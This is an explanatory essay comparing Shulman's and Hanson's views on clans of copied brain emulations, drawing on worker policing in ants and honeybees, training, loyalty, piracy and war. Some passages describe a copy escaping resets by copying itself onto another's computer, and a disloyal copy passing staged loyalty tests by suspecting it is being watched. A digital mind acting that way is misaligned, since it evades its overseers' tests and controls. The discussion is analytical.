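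Active ovaries alone do not provoke an attack. In a follow-up experiment, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), researchers put fertile ants into colonies in the foraging phase, and nobody attacked them. The victims in the first study had an unusual mixture of chemicals on their skin, so the attackers may detect ants that do not respond to the larvae at all. Such policing would be fairly selective, targeting ants with faulty regulation rather than all fertile ants.

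Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003) had earlier reported policing among clones in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*. They found that workers of *Platythyrea punctata* attacked nestmates who started to reproduce, and that this could make the group more efficient. Teseo and colleagues warn that this case is less clear than it first seemed, because *P. punctata* colonies often merge. Many therefore contain several lineages, and policing is more intense in these mixed colonies. The raider ants are therefore better evidence that identical animals sometimes police one another.

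Copies of one template could also diverge as they worked different jobs, so a clan might need policing even if it admitted no outsiders. Judging by the raider ants, offending copies could be worth removing even if they made up less than 1% of the group.

### Lineages that cheat

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Young workers lay a few eggs without mating, then stop and take over the work outside the nest. Some colonies also contain larger ants, called cheaters, that lay more eggs and do little work. Cheaters belong to a separate lineage, which can spread from one colony to another. They seem to be uncommon. Satow, Satoh and Hirota (2013), in *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*, found them in only three of more than 200 colonies they collected over five years. Earlier work had found that they made up under 4% of the ants in a colony.

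Satow and colleagues also showed how easily unrelated clones can merge. They put 500 ants from each of two colonies, collected more than 50 kilometres apart, into a container with a single nest. The ants bit one another at first, but the biting and threats stopped within five days. The ants kept living together even when the researchers offered them two nests. When nest sites are scarce before winter, sharing with strangers may be better than fighting them.

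Raider ants are less tolerant. When Kronauer and colleagues introduced foreign workers, the residents were significantly more hostile to them than to nestmates in eight of nine pairings between different lineages, but in only two of ten pairings within the same lineage. This kind of recognition would protect a clan from strangers but would be much less useful against a disloyal emulation copied from the clan's own template.

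The Cape honeybee of South Africa has produced a far more destructive lineage. Its workers can have daughters without mating. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015, *Cancer*) report that one clone of these workers has been invading the colonies of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, since 1990. The invaders lay eggs, the hosts raise them, and the new bees lay more eggs. Ducasse and colleagues call the result a lethal and highly contagious "social cancer".

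The members of the invading clone are about as closely related as animals can be, but this does not protect the colony they live in. The equivalent emulation would be a variant that spent all its resources on copying itself. If it could move between clans, it might survive even after ruining its first host. Ducasse and colleagues argue that cheaters usually stay rare in nature because groups have evolved ways to control them, and that they proliferate when an environment is disturbed and rich in resources. Such a variant would find little spare hardware in Shulman's competitive market, unless it could take hardware that other emulations were already paying for.

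### Resets and the single-cell stage

A person's cells collect mutations throughout life, and some of these cause cancer. These cheating cells don't spread to the next generation, because a child grows from a single fertilised cell and mutations in a parent's skin or liver disappear when the parent dies. Kronauer and colleagues point out that an ant colony founded by a single queen gets similar protection, because she leaves any cheating workers behind in her old nest. Raider ants, however, probably start new colonies by splitting off a group of workers, which could include a mutant that lays too many eggs. Such a mutant could pass from colony to colony, so these ants may have a particular need for policing.

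Regularly replacing workers from a saved template, as Shulman proposes, would have much the same effect. These resets could be far more frequent than animal generations, perhaps after every task.

A fault in the starting point is harder to deal with. A harmful mutation in a fertilised egg affects the whole animal, which may die without offspring, so natural selection tends to remove such mutations. A flaw in a template would likewise reach every copy, but the owner could keep using the template until somebody noticed. Resetting the copies to the template would restore the flaw each time.

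Resets also erase what the workers have learned. An owner who wanted to keep a new skill might save an experienced worker as the next template, but this would also keep any change in that worker's values. If the owner regularly did this with many workers, the clan would start to resemble the raider ants, whose new colonies inherit a group of workers from the old one.

Starting from a single cell also doesn't prevent cancer within one animal's lifetime, so the body needs an immune system to find and destroy abnormal cells. Teseo and colleagues compare this to the ants' executions. In Tasmanian devils, some cancers spread from one animal to another and so outlive the body they began in. An emulation that copied itself onto somebody else's computer before its next reset would escape in a similar way, and resetting the rest of the clan would not affect that copy.

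## Would a self-sacrificing clan outcompete other organisations?

A self-sacrificing clan would probably have only a modest advantage over other well-run organisations in most markets. Shulman argues that a clan whose members accept deletion could get more work out of each computer, train its workers faster, rely on their loyalty and control their numbers. Self-concerned emulations could match much of this with contracts and property rights. Shared aims matter more where no court can enforce a contract, such as between hostile states.

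### Copies that work for an hour

People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops when they sleep. Shulman therefore thinks fresh copies, saved at their best, could do several times as much work. For a longer job, one worker would study the background, and copies of that worker would then each do a part.

Suppose an ordinary emulation works 12 hours a day at an average of 80% of its peak, and its computer has to keep running while it sleeps and relaxes. It does the equivalent of 9.6 peak hours of work a day. On the same computer, 24 copies that each work for one hour, one after another, would do 24 peak hours, or 2.5 times as much. If each copy spent its first ten minutes reading instructions, they would do 20 peak hours, or about 2.1 times as much. For the copies to do five times as much, even without needing instructions, the ordinary emulation would have to average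 only 40% of its peak over its 12 hours.

Hanson (2016) gives a similar figure in *The Age of Em*. "Em" is his word for an emulation, and a "spur" is a copy that starts work at the beginning of the day and ends or retires by the end of it. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they lose the chance to learn from their tasks. A clan would therefore need to keep some workers running for longer to get better at its work.

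Robin Hanson said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that most emulations would be spurs that last only a few hours. He and Shulman both expect copies to end in enormous numbers, but they disagree about what would make the copies accept it. Hanson's emulations regard the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, and they have no special devotion to a cause.

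### Contracts and cheap retirement

In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson proposes that emulations agree to terms before anyone copies them. A new copy would start with certain resources and accept that its life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson compares this to the situation of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough food. He grants that there would be some selection for emulations that accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to produce loyal devotion to a superorganism.

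Every copy would remember agreeing, but some might change their minds when the time came. Somebody would then have to enforce the contract, and a superorganism would avoid that expense. The saving may be small, since an employer who controls the computer can stop the program. It would be larger if workers could escape or do damage before then.

Bostrom thinks a superorganism's advantage would be particularly strong if the law banned deleting or indefinitely suspending emulations without their consent. Other employers would then have to support obsolete workers forever, while a superorganism's surplus members would delete themselves. The advantage would shrink if employers could delete emulations at will, though a superorganism would still need less supervision and face no resistance to deletions.

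Even under a ban, employers might have a cheap alternative to deletion. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. A worker who refused deletion could retire to that speed at about a millionth of the cost. If one job employed 24 hour-long copies a day, it would take about 114 years to produce a million retirees, and running them all would cost about as much as running one worker, not counting storage. A ban would therefore greatly favour superorganisms only if it also entitled surplus copies to run near working speed.

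### Mass experiments in training

Shulman considers better training even more important than keeping workers fresh, because its gains can accumulate. The mass experiments that could make copies more willing to sacrifice themselves could also make them better at their jobs, with the best performer from each round used as the template for the next. An organisation could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. If each round raised productivity by 5%, nineteen rounds would compound to slightly more than the 2.5-fold gain from hour-long workers.

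Shulman thinks superorganisms would gain most if successful techniques depended on the peculiarities of a particular person, because such techniques would be useful only to that person's clan. Rivals could adopt any technique that worked on everybody.

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson accepts that one intensely trained emulation might supply all the workers for some range of tasks. Such workers would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate a bit better. But he sees no reason why this should produce much more coordination across a whole economy. The experiments also don't require subjects with shared aims if the subjects can agree in advance to end or retire when they fail.

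Consent is harder to defend when the experiments can cause mental illness. An emulation that agrees to be deleted has not necessarily agreed to an hour of terror first. A superorganism might volunteer for such experiments more readily than its rivals, which would give it a real but unpleasant advantage.

### Loyalty

Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that filling every post with copies of one tested emulation would help less than Shulman expects. Two copies with the same goal can still coordinate poorly if they have different information. Evolution and culture have also long shaped people to work in loyal teams, and pushing their minds further in that direction would probably make them worse in other ways, perhaps less mentally agile.

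He also points out that values are more uniform within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, we might expect to see more of it in large groups. However, none of these groups could restore its members from a saved state. That ability removes one of the main causes of the pattern, so the pattern is weaker evidence about clans of emulations.

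Replacing copies before their values change works well for short tasks, but if a job takes months to learn, an emulation's values may change in that time. The organisation can then replace it and lose the experience, or keep it and test its loyalty again.

Self-interested emulations might also be fairly trustworthy. In Hanson's scenario, they agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation that saw an unusual chance to steal would suspect a test and not steal. The same suspicion would make Shulman's staged situations less informative, because a disloyal emulation could pass them by being careful. Inspecting the software would avoid this problem if anyone knew how to read a person's loyalties from it.

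Hanson also describes a way for emulations to trust each other without revealing secrets. Suppose a manager has a good reason for a decision but can't make it public. She and a doubtful colleague each send a spur into a sealed program, which Hanson calls a safe. Her spur explains the reason, the colleague's spur judges it, and the safe outputs only a yes or no. The colleague learns whether he would have agreed, even if his aims differ from hers.

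### Unlicensed copies

An organisation that spends heavily on improving a worker needs to earn the money back. Suppose each copy of the improved worker costs 1 a day to run and earns 3 a day as long as there are only 1,000 copies. The organisation then makes 2,000 a day above running costs. If the copies multiply until competition pushes their wage down to 1, it no longer makes anything above running costs.

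Shulman thinks patents and copyright could help limit copying, but firms would be far more tempted to pirate workers than they are to pirate software today, because most firms spend much more on labour than on software. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers without legal enforcement.

Their restraint would not stop an outsider from stealing a copy. Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post that even a perfectly united clan would need property rights to protect it from theft and enslavement by others. Once those rights existed, applying them among the clan's own members would cost little extra. In his book, he adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The improved worker is an exception, because its wage is well above its running cost.

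A loyal copy might refuse to work for the thief, which supports Shulman's argument. But the thief could restart the same copy as often as he liked and try a different lie or threat each time, until one worked.

### The cost of using one template

Hanson warns in an Overcoming Bias post that an organisation built from brief copies of one central emulation could innovate much less. Copies adapt differently to different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task.

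Bostrom suggests training the copies in different professions, which would give the clan many skills but not a wider range of talents. He adds that how much this matters depends on the work and on how capable the best template is. Large organisations need many kinds of people today partly because few people are very good at many things.

Honeybees provide some evidence that genetic uniformity can harm a colony. *Genetic Diversity in Honey Bee Colonies Enhances Productivity and Fitness* (Mattila and Seeley, 2007) compared colonies whose workers had one father with colonies whose workers had fifteen. The diverse colonies established new nests faster, foraged more and stored more food. They also produced more males and survived the winter better. Workers with the same father have a relatedness of 3/4, while the average is about 0.28 in a colony where fifteen fathers sire equal shares of the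 workers. The colonies with lower relatedness did better, so the benefits of diversity must have outweighed any loss of cooperation.

Other experiments suggest why. Jones, Myerscough and colleagues (2004), in *Honey Bee Nest Thermoregulation*, found that diverse colonies kept their brood at a steadier temperature. Workers with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures, so the colony is less likely to overreact. Seeley and Tarpy (2007), in *Queen Promiscuity Lowers Disease within Honeybee Colonies*, exposed colonies to a bacterial disease of the larvae, which was less severe when the queen had mated with ten males rather than one.

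A clan could probably copy the first benefit by giving its members different instructions. Protection against disease is harder to reproduce. A lie or a piece of malicious software that worked on one copy would probably work on the others, and different professional training might not help. The experiments don't show how much this would harm a clan of emulations, and even the bees with one father were not clones.

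### A war that kills nine-tenths of the winners

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. He argues that the losses would be no worse for a superorganism than everyday deletion, because it could replace its members as it built new hardware. It would therefore be more willing to attack.

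A winner reduced to 10% of its former size has to grow tenfold to recover, which takes about 3.3 doublings. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. If the winner doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks.

This calculation assumes that the surviving economy grows as fast as before. It might grow more slowly if retaliation destroyed chip factories, and Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities, which would be easy targets. The calculation also ignores other powers. One that stayed out of the war would grow tenfold in the same ten weeks, so the winner would regain its old size but be only a tenth as large relative to that power as it was before the war. The attack looks much more attractive in a world with only two powers, as in Shulman's example.

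In Bostrom's version, the attackers can accept losing nine-tenths of their population because they can restore the dead from backups. But self-concerned emulations could keep backups too. Anyone who regarded a restored backup as herself would expect death to mean losing some recent memories and waiting for a new computer. Shulman's contrast between the two powers then depends much more on how many people hold that view of survival than on whether they share aims.

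Hanson expects that emulations would not need to fear death but would still fear the destruction war causes. The same applies to superorganisms. A clan may be indifferent to losing 90% of its members, but it needs computers, power stations and factories to achieve anything, and war can destroy these, while everyday deletion leaves them intact. Superorganisms would probably be harder to deter than populations that fear death, but not nearly as hard as Shulman's comparison with everyday deletion implies.

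### Clans and firms in *The Age of Em*

Hanson also expects copies of one person to cooperate closely. In his scenario, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. The clan raises money, accepts legal liability, negotiates over jobs and acts as a unit in politics. To stay united, it avoids situations where its members would argue or compete.

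However, the organisation that does the work is usually a firm rather than a clan. Firms employ teams whose members have different sources of information and styles of thinking, and often copy a whole team at once. Clans buy shares in the firms that employ their members, which gives each side a reason to trust the other.

In these firms, close ties within clans might lead a manager to promote her own copies over better candidates, or an expert to protect another member of his clan. Hanson considers clan nepotism a more serious problem than family nepotism is today, and he expects strong rules against it. He also thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs. Shulman argues that loyalty among copies makes an organisation more efficient, but in Hanson's firms it can also reduce efficiency.

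Clans could also be much larger than any working group. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, mentions billions or even trillions of copies in each clan. The table compares clans with a typical honeybee colony.

| | Honeybee colony | Clan in *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|
| What unites members | Kinship and a shared nest | Shared memories, trust, money and reputation |
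| Who reproduces | Mainly the queen | Any member whose copies can find work |
| How members handle conflict | Workers remove one another's eggs | The clan keeps members from competing and answers for what they do |
| Size of the cooperating unit | Tens of thousands | Possibly billions or more, but daily work takes place in mixed teams |

Hanson's scenario does move some way towards Shulman's. In his blog post *The Future of Inequality*, he expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each type of product. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. The causes it gives include chance differences in how clans' wealth grows and better knowledge of which clan suits which job, neither of which requires self-sacrifice.
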